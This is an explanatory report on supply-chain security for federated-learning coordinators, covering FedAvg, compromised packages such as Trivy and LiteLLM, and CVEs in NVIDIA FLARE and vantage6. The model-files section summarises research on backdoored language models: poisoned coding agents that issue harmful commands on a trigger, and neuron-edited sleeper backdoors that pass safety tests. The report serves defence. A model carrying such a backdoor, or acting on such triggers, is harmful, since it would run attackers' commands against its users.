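# Software supply-chain security of the coordinator in federated learning

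## What a coordinator does in federated learning and why its software must be trusted

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each hospital, bank or phone trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central service merges into a shared model. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016. Google and Apple have since used it for keyboard and speech features, and other groups have built federations of hospitals and of banks.

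The coordinator is the party that runs the central service. It admits the participants (also called sites), sends them the model and the code that trains it, and combines what they return. Much of the software it uses comes from others: open-source frameworks, libraries, operating-system images and build tools. These make up its software supply chain. A flaw or a tampered component in that chain can harm every site at once, even when the coordinator is honest and careful.

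### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a training process that fits most of the common algorithms. The server repeats five steps until an engineer stops it:

1. The server selects participants from those that are eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the current model and a training program.
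3. Each participant runs the program on its own data and so computes an update to the model.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may leave out the slowest participants once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

So the participants receive a program as well as a set of numbers, and they run that program next to their private data.

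The usual rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg. All 14 platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compare offer it, and several offer nothing else. It is an average in which a site with more data counts for more:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{n_1 + \dots + n_K}$$

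Here $G_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $K$ is the number of sites in the round, $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the update from site $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of records site $i$ trained on.

Take five hospitals with 100,000 patient records between them, and follow a single parameter of the model that stands at 0.500 before the round.

| Hospital | Records | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
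| A | 10,000 | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.010 |
| B | 20,000 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.010 |
| C | 30,000 | 0.30 | +0.02 | +0.006 |
| D | 15,000 | 0.15 | +0.04 | +0.006 |
| E | 25,000 | 0.25 | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The last column adds up to +0.007, so the coordinator sends out 0.507 for the next round. Hospital A knows its own update of +0.10 and the new value, but not the other four updates, so it cannot redo the sum.

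### A few institutions or millions of devices

Federations come in two very different sizes. Avent and colleagues put the typical federation of institutions ("cross-silo") at 2 to 100 participants. Each has a name and an address, is almost always available, and can take part in every round. A federation of devices ("cross-device") has a population of one million to ten billion. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, and 5% or more of them are expected to drop out. Each device will probably take part only once in a given task.

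For software trust, the difference is mostly in who can check the software. A hospital has administrators who can read a job before running it, ask the coordinator for documents, or refuse. A phone's owner can do little of this. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that under Google's earlier system, owners could inspect the software on their own device with substantial effort, but could not verify what ran on the server. The system that replaced it for Google's Android keyboard uploads encrypted training data, which only programs published in advance can decrypt, and only inside protected server hardware. This considerably changes what owners must accept, since raw data now leaves the phone, though in encrypted form. Institutional federations, the main concern in what follows, mostly keep the older arrangement.

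### What the server is made of

Suppose the five hospitals' coordinator runs its server from a container image, a packaged file system containing a program and the libraries and settings it needs to run the same way on any machine. The coordinator rebuilds this image every night, starting from a base operating system, then adding Python, a machine-learning library, a federated learning framework and finally a small amount of its own code. Everything in the image that the coordinator's staff did not write is a dependency, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own.

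The image has a name and a tag, such as "fl-server:latest". The coordinator can point that tag to new content at any time, and does so nightly. A digest identifies one exact version of the image. It is a short string computed from the content by a cryptographic hash function, so changing even one byte of the image changes the digest. A hospital that reviewed "fl-server:latest" on Monday has therefore reviewed only the version with that day's digest, and the same tag can refer to a different version on Tuesday.

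A digital signature ties a digest to a signer. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this signer signed exactly this content, but not that the content is harmless. People rely on a certificate authority to sign certificates stating which party a public key belongs to. No higher authority vouches for the authority's own "root" certificate, so sites need to get it, or its digest, by a route they already trust.

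Published security flaws carry a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier and usually a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10, where 9.0 and above is critical. The base score describes the flaw in general, not its effect in a particular deployment. An attacker may be unable to reach a flaw rated 9.8 in an image-decoding library if the server never opens images, while a flaw rated 6 in the program that issues certificates could matter a great deal. A component planted by an attacker will often have no CVE on the day it arrives.

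If the nightly build takes the newest version of each dependency, both repairs and bad releases reach the hospitals' coordinator within a day.

### The coordinator's jobs

Averaging is a small part of the coordinator's work. Before the first round, someone has to decide who belongs to the federation. In NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework for federated learning, a project administrator runs a provisioning tool that creates a root certificate authority and issues certificates to the server, the sites and the users. By default, the server and each site then check one another's certificates whenever they connect. According to NVIDIA's security overview, the server also gives each site a signed token at login that must accompany every later message. OpenFL, another framework, also uses a certificate authority to sign each participant's certificate.

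Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator see the sum of the sites' updates but no individual update. The sites need each other's public keys for this protocol. Because they normally have no direct connections to one another, the coordinator also relays these keys.

The coordinator also routinely sends jobs to the sites, each containing the model's design, its settings and the training scripts. In FedAvg-type workflows, FLARE combines the sites' updates on the server and saves the resulting model as a checkpoint on a disk the server can reach. Anyone who can write to that disk can change the model from which the next run starts. Finally, the coordinator distributes new training code and new versions of the framework, so changes made to them on the server reach the sites.

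### The payment-fraud project

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) shows these jobs in a working system. The team came from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York, Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo. Their proof of concept simulated five banks on NVIDIA's own cloud, each with 200,000 synthetic transactions, so every weight in the averaging formula is one fifth. They measured the models by F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both catching fraud and avoiding false alarms. The shared model scored 0.903, compared with 0.643 for models trained on one bank's data alone and 0.925 for a model trained on the pooled data. The improvement over training alone would give banks a reason to join.

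Administrators generated a startup kit for each site in the FLARE Dashboard, a web interface, and sent it to the institution, which needed it to join. Each kit contained configuration files, login credentials and certificates, all cryptographically signed. The configuration specified the network address to contact, the computing resources to allot and the security policies to apply. Administrators then submitted jobs through the dashboard, which sent them to all the clients automatically. FLARE also kept the custom training code and model definitions synchronised across the sites.

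Each bank had to trust the dashboard and every account with administrator rights on it. The signature on a kit shows that the kit has not changed since the holder of the root key signed it, but an intruder who controls the signing system can also produce valid signatures, and the dashboard has had a vulnerability of its own. The banks also had to trust the training scripts in each job and the container image beneath them, which added Python packages to NVIDIA's PyTorch image. Finally, they had to trust an easily overlooked tracking server that ran MLflow, a program for recording experiments. The clients sent their metrics and model checkpoints to this server.

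Some of this trust is avoidable. In FLARE's ordinary provisioning, the kit arrives with the site's private key inside, so whoever made the kit could have kept a copy of the key and could impersonate the site. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes a newer option in which each site creates its own key and sends the administrator only a certificate signing request. The site then checks the root certificate against a digest that the administrator sends through a separate trusted channel. This option does not directly support features that need matching configuration at every site, such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. A federation that wants homomorphic encryption has to use central provisioning.

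Roth and colleagues list three limits of their study, including that they assumed honest participants throughout. They do not list the equally large assumption that the server's software was sound.

### Whom the research worries about

This omission is typical of the security literature on federated learning, much of which concerns malicious participants, especially those who poison the shared model by sending corrupted updates to damage or bias it. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) selected 217 of some 2,000 papers and found that poisoning was the dominant topic, especially in 2023 and 2024. Their table of ten security threats classifies attackers as insiders or outsiders and never mentions the server. A second table lists eight privacy threats and attributes one to the server, which sends different models to different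 participants in the same round to compare their responses.

A newer survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), similarly assigns attacks on the model's performance to participants only, and attacks that extract information to both participants and servers. This is hard to reconcile with another of its tables, which lists the server as able to manipulate the shared model directly. *No More Guessing* (2026) continues a line of research, dating back to at least 2022, on malicious servers that send out doctored parameters to make private data easier to recover from the updates. But this work, too, treats the server mainly as a threat to privacy, and none of the surveys' tables has a row for server software that a third party has altered.

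The emphasis looks stranger once the effort on each side is counted. Chen and colleagues work through a federation of 100 clients in which the server picks ten at random for each round. To have at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100. The coordinator is in every round. (Among five hospitals that all take part each time, selection protects nobody, but breaking into one hospital still gives control of only one update.)

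### Compromised and malicious coordinators

Avent and colleagues define the attacker at the server as someone with root access to it, "either by design or by compromising the device". Grouping the two cases makes sense for studying protocols, but not for studying defences. A malicious coordinator is run by the attacker. A compromised coordinator has an honest operator, but an attacker controls its software or credentials.

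An honest operator wants to find the intruder. It can verify signatures before installing anything, keep logs, rebuild from clean sources, revoke keys and warn the sites. A malicious operator can disable all of these defenses, so only checks outside its control, such as those the sites make themselves, offer much protection against it. An intruder may also have less access than the operator, though at worst it gets everything the operator has. A bad library inside the aggregation program starts with that program's privileges, and it cannot directly sign certificates with the root key if that key is on a different machine.

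GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, a government guide to federated learning, comes closer to this than the surveys do. It has a row for supply-chain compromise, which lists signed containers, fixed dependency versions, software inventories and image scanning as remedies. A separate row covers the "honest-but-curious" coordinator, which follows the protocol but reads what it can. The guide does not connect the two rows, although a supply-chain compromise can make an honest coordinator behave like a hostile one.

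The confidentiality of the updates is the most studied target of such an attacker. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct training records from updates, though large batches and long local training make this harder. Chen and colleagues report that more than half of the industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation. On those platforms, the server software can read each site's update as it arrives.

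An attacker who controls the coordinator can also corrupt the model. According to *PRoVeFL* (2026), a malicious server can drop some updates, alter others, or send back a false model. In the hospital example, leaving out B and E would move the parameter to 0.540 instead of 0.507, and none of the five hospitals could tell from its own figures. A hospital that tested the new model on its own patients would notice a crude failure, but probably not a backdoor, which changes the model's answers only when a particular trigger appears in the input.

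Code execution at the sites is the most serious risk because it reaches the raw data. Raj P V and colleagues write that the server "has no access to or control over clients' data". This is the usual promise of federated learning, but it holds only while the training program does what the sites believe it does. Averaging and secure aggregation don't limit what that program reads or where it sends the data. Only the restrictions that a site imposes on its own machines can do that. If Tuesday's rebuild brings in a library that can tamper with outgoing jobs, and the hospitals run those jobs unchecked, a single break-in lets the attacker run code alongside the patient records at all five hospitals.

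## How vulnerable or malicious code reaches the coordinator

The staff of the hospitals' coordinator write only a small part of the code it runs. Many other people handle the rest between when it is written and when it runs on the server, and someone can introduce a flaw at any stage, by accident or on purpose.

| Stage | Accidental fault | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | A programmer makes a mistake and reviewers miss it | Change the code with a stolen developer account |
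| Third-party packages | A library several layers down has a flaw | Publish a bad version of a trusted library |
| Build system | A misconfigured job leaves secrets readable | Steal publishing keys, or alter the output while the source stays clean |
| Registry | An old, flawed version stays on offer | Upload a file under the project's name, or move a tag |
| Deployment | An administrator leaves a service open to the internet | Swap the image or its settings with a stolen login |
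| Updates | A repair comes late or brings a new flaw | Send the bad version down the normal update route |
| Starting checkpoint | Poor training data makes the model unreliable | Hide code in the file, or behaviour in the model's weights |
| Firmware and hardware | The maker's firmware has a flaw that nobody patches | Install code beneath the operating system |

A build system automatically tests, scans and packages code, and it usually holds the passwords or tokens needed to publish the result. A registry stores finished packages or images for others to download. Python's main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI).

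Attackers used several of these routes in 2026. In June a worm named Miasma planted its code in dozens of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. The worm did not need a poisoned package in a registry, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. Microsoft restored the repositories and warned a small number of customers who might have downloaded from them. In July the security firm Intel 471 warned that attacks increasingly target developers' identities and build pipelines (Underhill, 2026, *Intel 471 Warns of Expanding Software Supply Chain Attacks*). These targets make sense for attackers because one publishing account can reach every user of a package.

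### Accidental flaws and planted code

An accidental vulnerability does no harm until an attacker finds it and can reach it. The maintainers want to fix it, so installing their newest version normally removes it. Planted malicious code acts as soon as it runs, usually from inside the network, and the danger comes from installing the newest version.

The advice to users can therefore be to downgrade instead of upgrade. In its advisory on the attack on LiteLLM, a popular AI library, GitLab classifies the attack as "Embedded Malicious Code", a category in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and tells users to go back to an earlier version. Attackers have also targeted deployed copies of LiteLLM, which did not require planting anything in the package. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways,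 in which intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

If a coordinator rebuilds every night, waiting a few days before installing new versions would reduce its exposure to new malware. It would also delay fixes, unless urgent ones are exempt from the wait.

Malicious code also requires a different clean-up from an accidental flaw. The operator can patch an accidental flaw and then look for signs that anyone exploited it, and often nobody did. If the machine has run code that steals credentials, the operator has to assume that every secret on it has been stolen.

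### Why one coordinator multiplies the harm

A vulnerable or malicious library in the coordinator's shared image or training job reaches all five hospitals on the same day, because the coordinator distributes the same software to every site to keep them identical. A library that one hospital installs for its own use harms only that hospital.

The coordinator's credentials are at least as valuable to an attacker as its image. Its machines may hold the administrators' logins, a token for publishing new images, the keys to cloud storage and the root key that signs the sites' certificates. A thief who copies the root key can issue a valid certificate for a false server or an invented hospital. The thief can still do this after the bad library is deleted, so the federation has to replace the root certificate and every certificate that depends on it, which means work at every site.

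### The Trivy scanner

Trivy is an open-source program that checks code and container images for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build systems. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, gives a timeline of how attackers took over the program.

In late February 2026 the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced some but not all of its credentials. It also did not revoke the old ones all at once, according to the company's explanation in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. For a few days, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as the team created them.

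On 19 March, the attackers used the access they had kept to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of "trivy-action", a ready-made step that other projects insert into their builds to run the scanner. "fl-server:latest" has the same weakness, because the content behind a tag can change while its name stays the same. Projects that had relied on one tag for years received new code without making any changes themselves.

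The attackers also copied the author names, dates and messages of the original changes, so the history looked ordinary at a glance. The altered step stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours, though Aqua Security treats trivy-action as unsafe until 05:40 UTC the next morning. The attackers regained access and published two more malicious images on 22 March. Aqua's commercial edition was unaffected because it adopts changes from the open-source version late and only after a security review.

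### The LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Its maintainers ran Trivy in their build system. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three reasons why this did so much harm. The build did not fix which version of Trivy it used, so it took in the compromised one. All the steps of the build shared one environment, which the compromised version could read. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries.

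On 24 March, five days after the malicious Trivy release, the attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 (at 10:39 UTC) and 1.82.8 (at 10:52 UTC). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the attacker seems to have bypassed the official build and uploaded the packages directly. The project's main source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

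In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran every time Python started in that environment, so the malware worked even if no program there ever used LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the company that first reported the attack, describes what it did:

1. It collected login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes configurations, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets.
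2. It encrypted this material and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own but did not belong to the project.
3. It tried to install a lasting backdoor on the machine and, where it could, on others.

The third step was most dangerous in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. If the malware found a Kubernetes access token, it read the secrets of the whole cluster, including those of unrelated applications. It then tried to start a container with full privileges on every machine and install the backdoor from there. The token's permissions would determine how far it got. In a loosely configured cluster, one image containing LiteLLM could have exposed the coordinator's aggregation server, certificate service and experiment tracker.

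Estimates of how long the packages were available differ. The maintainers put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times almost exactly three hours apart. The maintainers' figure is hard to believe because PyPI's records show that the first malware report arrived only after 79 minutes.

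Users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times in that window. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 in 152 minutes, so a little under half of all installs took the newest version automatically. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because an automated build can download the same package many times a day. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

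A bug in the malware helped end the attack, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. At FutureSearch, where LiteLLM had been installed as a dependency of a code editor plugin, the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated.

Suppose the hospitals' coordinator is in California and rebuilds its image nightly at 4 a.m. On 24 March that was 11:00 UTC, 21 minutes after the first malicious upload and well before the quarantine. If anything in the image depended on LiteLLM without fixing its version, the rebuild would have installed the malware.

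A coordinator that trains an image classifier may have no use for LiteLLM, but it could well use a scanner like Trivy. GovTech Singapore's guide rightly recommends container image scanning, but a scanner has to read nearly everything it checks, and teams tend to run it inside the build, next to the publishing keys. A scanner needs current vulnerability data, which it can get without being reinstalled for every run, and it doesn't need permission to publish. LiteLLM's maintainers have since begun to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments. Scanners were frequent targets in this campaign. Help Net Security reports that the same group, TeamPCP, compromised tools from the security company Checkmarx the day before it reached LiteLLM.

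### The PyTorch Lightning packages

A case closer to federated learning involved PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library for organising model training. On 30 April 2026, its maintainers announced that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on PyPI contained malicious code that appeared to harvest credentials. In their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), they told users to go back to 2.6.1, replace all exposed credentials and rebuild affected machines from a clean state. They were still looking for the root cause when they last updated the advisory on 12 May.

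Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account and says the malware also published infected versions of other packages. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* notes technical similarities to the LiteLLM attack. It also reports a claim of responsibility in TeamPCP's name, which nobody has independently verified.

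A training library runs at the sites that hold the training data, so in a federation that used Lightning, an update to the shared training image could have spread the malware beyond the coordinator to every site. The maintainers' advisory describes the theft of credentials, not of training records, but a stolen database password may be enough to give a thief access to a hospital's records.

The maintainers warned users on the first day, but the Python community's advisory database did not publish its entry until 29 June, two months later. A tool that relied only on that database would not have reported the problem in May.

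None of the victims named in these accounts is a federated learning coordinator, and there is no confirmed public case of one being compromised in this way. The risk is inferred from the fact that coordinators use the same registries, build tools and training libraries as the projects that attackers did compromise. Credential theft is also hard for outsiders to detect, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

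### Model files

Training often starts from a checkpoint, a saved model that someone else has trained. The coordinator downloads it and sends it to the sites, so the checkpoint is as much a part of the supply chain as any library.

Opening a model file may be enough to cause harm, because Python's older "pickle" format can contain instructions that run as the file loads. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) refers to malicious pickle files on public model hubs. Scanners can look for embedded instructions, and the newer safetensors format avoids them by storing the model's numbers without any code.

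Some models come with Python code that runs during training. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) shows that this code can find passwords and similar secrets in private training data and make the model memorize them, so that an attacker can later extract them with a trigger. In a federation, an ordinary model update could carry these secrets out of a hospital, though averaging it with the other hospitals' updates might make them harder to recover.

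A checkpoint can also be dangerous without containing a malicious program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoors that a model learns in training. A file scanner finds only numbers in such a checkpoint. Microsoft published more on this threat in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Three of the same researchers contributed to a detailed experiment.

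*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in two small open-weight models by mixing poisoned examples into the training data, so that a trigger in the material the agent read would make it issue a harmful command. When the poisoned examples amounted to 10% or less of the clean ones, the attack never worked on unfamiliar projects. At 50%, it worked in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the command. That is a lot of poisoned data, but an attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint can use that much because they control all of its training data.

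The poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have made a careful user suspicious. So the researchers trained them further on harmless tasks. After 12 steps, the smaller model scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark, higher than the clean original's 31.0%, and the backdoor's success rate had risen from 94.8% to 96.2%.

A federation therefore shouldn't rely on honest training at the sites to remove a backdoor from the starting model. The experiment did not test whether hundreds of federated rounds would do more than a dozen steps. The consequences also depend on how the model is used. A backdoored coding agent can run commands on a user's machine, whereas a backdoored hospital classifier can only give wrong answers, though these are still serious.

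An attacker who can write to the coordinator's storage can plant a backdoor in the model without training anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the model rarely used these neurons, so it still behaved normally in standard safety tests. A compromised account, build pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the necessary access. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

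This is directly relevant to the disk where FLARE saves its checkpoints. AI agents can spot suspicious edits when asked to look, but reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. This is easy between training runs, when the checkpoint should not change. The coordinator can record a digest at the end of one run, keep it on another machine, and check the checkpoint against it before the next run. During a run, every round changes the weights, so the coordinator has to judge whether a change looks natural. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to spread changes across the weights, while an implant makes large changes in a few places.

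### Firmware and hardware

Firmware, the software built into a machine's components, starts before the operating system and can often control it. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium reported that attackers could sabotage AI models by tampering with firmware or with the host's system software. According to the summary in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the report treats the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker on the host could alter a model in memory while the file on disk still matched its digest.

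Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* describes flaws in the controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers that could let a remote attacker install a lasting backdoor and control everything on the server, including models and training data. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove such a backdoor. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) argues that a compromise at this level makes the security controls above it completely ineffective.

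Eclypsium, which sells products that check firmware, describes what attackers could do, not a known attack on a model. The package registry is a more pressing danger for most federations, because an attacker with a stolen token can use it to reach thousands of victims at once with little effort. Firmware matters more when the coordinator buys second-hand servers or leaves management controllers reachable from the internet. A coordinator that rents cloud machines can do little about their firmware and depends on the provider to keep it secure.

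## Flaws found in federated learning orchestration software

Orchestration software has to accept connections from every site, unpack what the sites send and decide who may do what. This makes its accidental flaws easier to reach than those in most of the libraries around it. The public record mostly concerns two frameworks, NVIDIA FLARE and vantage6. vantage6 is an open-source platform that sends analysis programs to the participants' machines, which it calls nodes. Seven flaws matter most here:

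| Flaw | Software | Class | Affected versions | Score | Access an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-34668 | FLARE | Unsafe deserialization | Before 2.1.4 | 9.8 | Network only |
| CVE-2023-23930 | vantage6 | Unsafe deserialization | Before 4.0.0 or 4.0.2 | 5.5 or 7.2 | Highly privileged account |
| CVE-2026-24186 | FLARE | Unsafe deserialization | Before 2.7.2 | 8.8 | A participant's credentials |
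| CVE-2026-24178 | FLARE dashboard | Broken authorization | Before 2.7.2 | 9.8 | Network only |
| CVE-2026-24204 | FLARE | Path traversal | Before 2.7.2 | 6.5 | Ordinary account |
| CVE-2024-21649 | vantage6 | Code injection | Before 4.2.0 | 8.8 | Ordinary account |
| CVE-2026-31220 | PySyft | Code injection | 0.9.5 and earlier | 9.8 | Ordinary account, and approval of the code |

### Why unpacking a message can run code

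A model update starts as objects in a program's memory, such as arrays of numbers with names and settings attached. To send the update, a site turns these objects into a string of bytes, which is called serialization. The coordinator then rebuilds the objects from the bytes, which is called deserialization.

Formats such as JSON describe only data, so a hostile sender can usually do nothing worse than supply bad values. Python's pickle format, which also makes some model files dangerous to open, lets a message name a function for the receiver to call while rebuilding an object. If that function runs system commands, the sender's commands run during unpacking. When the server then checks whether the update has the right shape and size, the commands have already run.

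FLARE used pickle for messages between the server and the sites until version 2.1.4. NVIDIA disclosed the flaw on 22 August 2022 in an advisory that CERT-Renater, the French academic security team, reprinted in *Note d'Information No. 2022/VULN309* (2022). An attacker needed no account, and operators had to upgrade because there was no workaround, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2022-34668 nvflare* (2022). Version 2.1.4 replaced pickle with MessagePack, a format for simple data that could not carry every object pickle had carried, so some users had to convert theirs to numerical arrays or raw bytes.

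FLARE had made a similar mistake by reading its configuration files with a function that could build arbitrary objects, although the same library offered a safe version. This flaw, CVE-2022-31605, also scored 9.8. OSV's *GHSA-hrf3-622q-8366* (2022) lists 2.1.2 as the fixed version, and users of older versions could switch to the safe function themselves.

### FLARE's own serializer

NVIDIA replaced pickle with the Flare Object Serializer (FOBS), which is built on MessagePack. NVIDIA's *Serialization* gives "security concerns" as the reason for the change, and NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* calls FOBS a "drop-in replacement for Pickle for security purposes".

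MessagePack can handle numbers, text, bytes, lists and dictionaries. For anything more complex, FOBS uses a decomposer, which is code written for one type of object. The sender's decomposer breaks the object into parts, and FOBS repeats this until only simple values are left. The receiver's copy of the decomposer then puts the object back together. FOBS does not send an object for which it has no decomposer.

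If programmers had to write every decomposer by hand, FOBS would handle only a short, closed list of types. To save them the work, it has generic decomposers for two broad families of classes, enums and dataclasses. NVIDIA's documentation describes a dataclass as a class whose constructor has no side effects, such as creating files or opening network connections. Software cannot easily confirm this about a class it has just received a request to load.

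In April 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a serious flaw in FOBS. A FOBS message includes the name of the type to rebuild, and the receiver loads the class with that name. As with pickle, the sender could therefore influence which code the receiver ran. According to NVIDIA's *What’s New in FLARE v2.7.2*, the receiver did not check the name before loading the class, so an authenticated participant could run any Python code on the aggregation server.

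Version 2.7.2 checks the name against an allowlist of built-in types before loading anything. Programmers can add their own types to the list, but each addition gives senders one more class to choose from, so a federation should review what the class does when instantiated.

The move away from pickle was still worthwhile. Pickle lets messages name functions by design, whereas FOBS lacked a check that NVIDIA could add without replacing the format. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) lists every version before 2.7.2 as affected. If that range is right, FOBS already had the flaw when NVIDIA adopted it as a security fix, more than three and a half years before the disclosure.

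The flaw also undermines an assumption in research on malicious participants, which mostly studies the harm they can do by sending bad updates. A thief with one hospital's credentials could have taken over the server instead of corrupting one update out of five, and then tried to reach the other four hospitals. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, but it made that assessment on 29 April, the day after disclosure.

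### Pickle in vantage6

vantage6 disclosed its own pickle problem in October 2023, more than a year after NVIDIA had replaced the format. Its algorithms used pickle by default to pack their inputs and outputs and to pass aggregated data around, as Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-23930 vantage6* explains. A hostile message could therefore have threatened whichever side opened it.

Users who could not upgrade could switch to JSON. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2023), vantage6's maintainers give 4.0.0 as the fixed version, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) counts everything before 4.0.2 as vulnerable. An operator still on 4.0.0 or 4.0.1 would do best to assume that NVD is right.

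### The dashboard that issues startup kits

The worst of FLARE's 2026 flaws was in the dashboard, where administrators manage users and generate startup kits. An attacker could exploit it without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and classifies it as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The "key" in this class of flaw is an identifier in a request, such as a user number, not a cryptographic key. The software finds the matching record but does not check whether the requester is allowed to access it.

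NVIDIA describes the possible effects only in general terms. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) lists privilege escalation, data tampering, information disclosure, code execution and denial of service. The dashboard's functions give a better idea of what was at stake. An attacker with full administrative access to it could:

- **Enrol a false site.** The server would accept the certificate in the new kit as genuine.
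- **Impersonate a real site.** A copy of hospital C's kit, with the private key inside, is enough to connect as hospital C.
- **Send out jobs.** With an administrator's credentials the attacker could submit training code to every site.
- **Change kits that sites have yet to collect.** A new site could end up connecting to the attacker's server or applying a weaker security policy.

The dashboard flaw also made the FOBS flaw more dangerous, because exploiting FOBS required a participant's credentials and an attacker could get those from the dashboard. Each flaw is scored separately, without accounting for the other. Upgrading to 2.7.2 fixes both but does not invalidate any kit that an intruder has already downloaded.

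NVIDIA disclosed the dashboard flaw, the FOBS flaw and a third flaw on 28 April 2026 (Vulners, *Security Bulletin*, 2026). The release notes for version 2.7.2 list the FOBS fix 25th out of 29 bug fixes and do not mention the dashboard flaw, so an administrator who relied on them could have missed how urgent the upgrade was.

The upgrade also added features, renamed parameters and came with a migration guide. Adapting to these changes is an obstacle for some teams. Saed, Alam and Roy (2026), in *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning*, analysed 495 Stack Overflow posts and 9,116 GitHub issues and pull requests, and found that dependency conflicts and breaking changes were among developers' most persistent difficulties. A team that has postponed several coordinator upgrades will find an urgent one harder to install.

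### Reading files outside the permitted folder

The third flaw, CVE-2026-24204, is a path traversal. A program meant to serve files from one folder may accept a file name containing "../", which means "go up one level", and serve files from outside that folder. NVIDIA's release notes describe such a fault in a component called FileRetriever, which now checks that each requested file is inside the permitted folder.

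Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) reports that a remote user could read arbitrary files on the system. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) gives the flaw a moderate score of 6.5 because the attacker can read files but not change them or stop the service. On a coordinator, though, those files might contain a private key or a cloud password, which the attacker could use to do much more than read files.

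### Jobs that carry unexpected code

Federated learning platforms run code sent by others, so they have to separate the code a user may run from the settings that go with it. vantage6 failed to do so in CVE-2024-21649. The settings were environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts, such as the address of a database. According to the vulnerability site CVELogic, before version 4.2.0 any logged-in user could inject code into an algorithm's environment variables and have it executed. A user with permission to run only approved algorithms might have been able to run unapproved code close to the private data.

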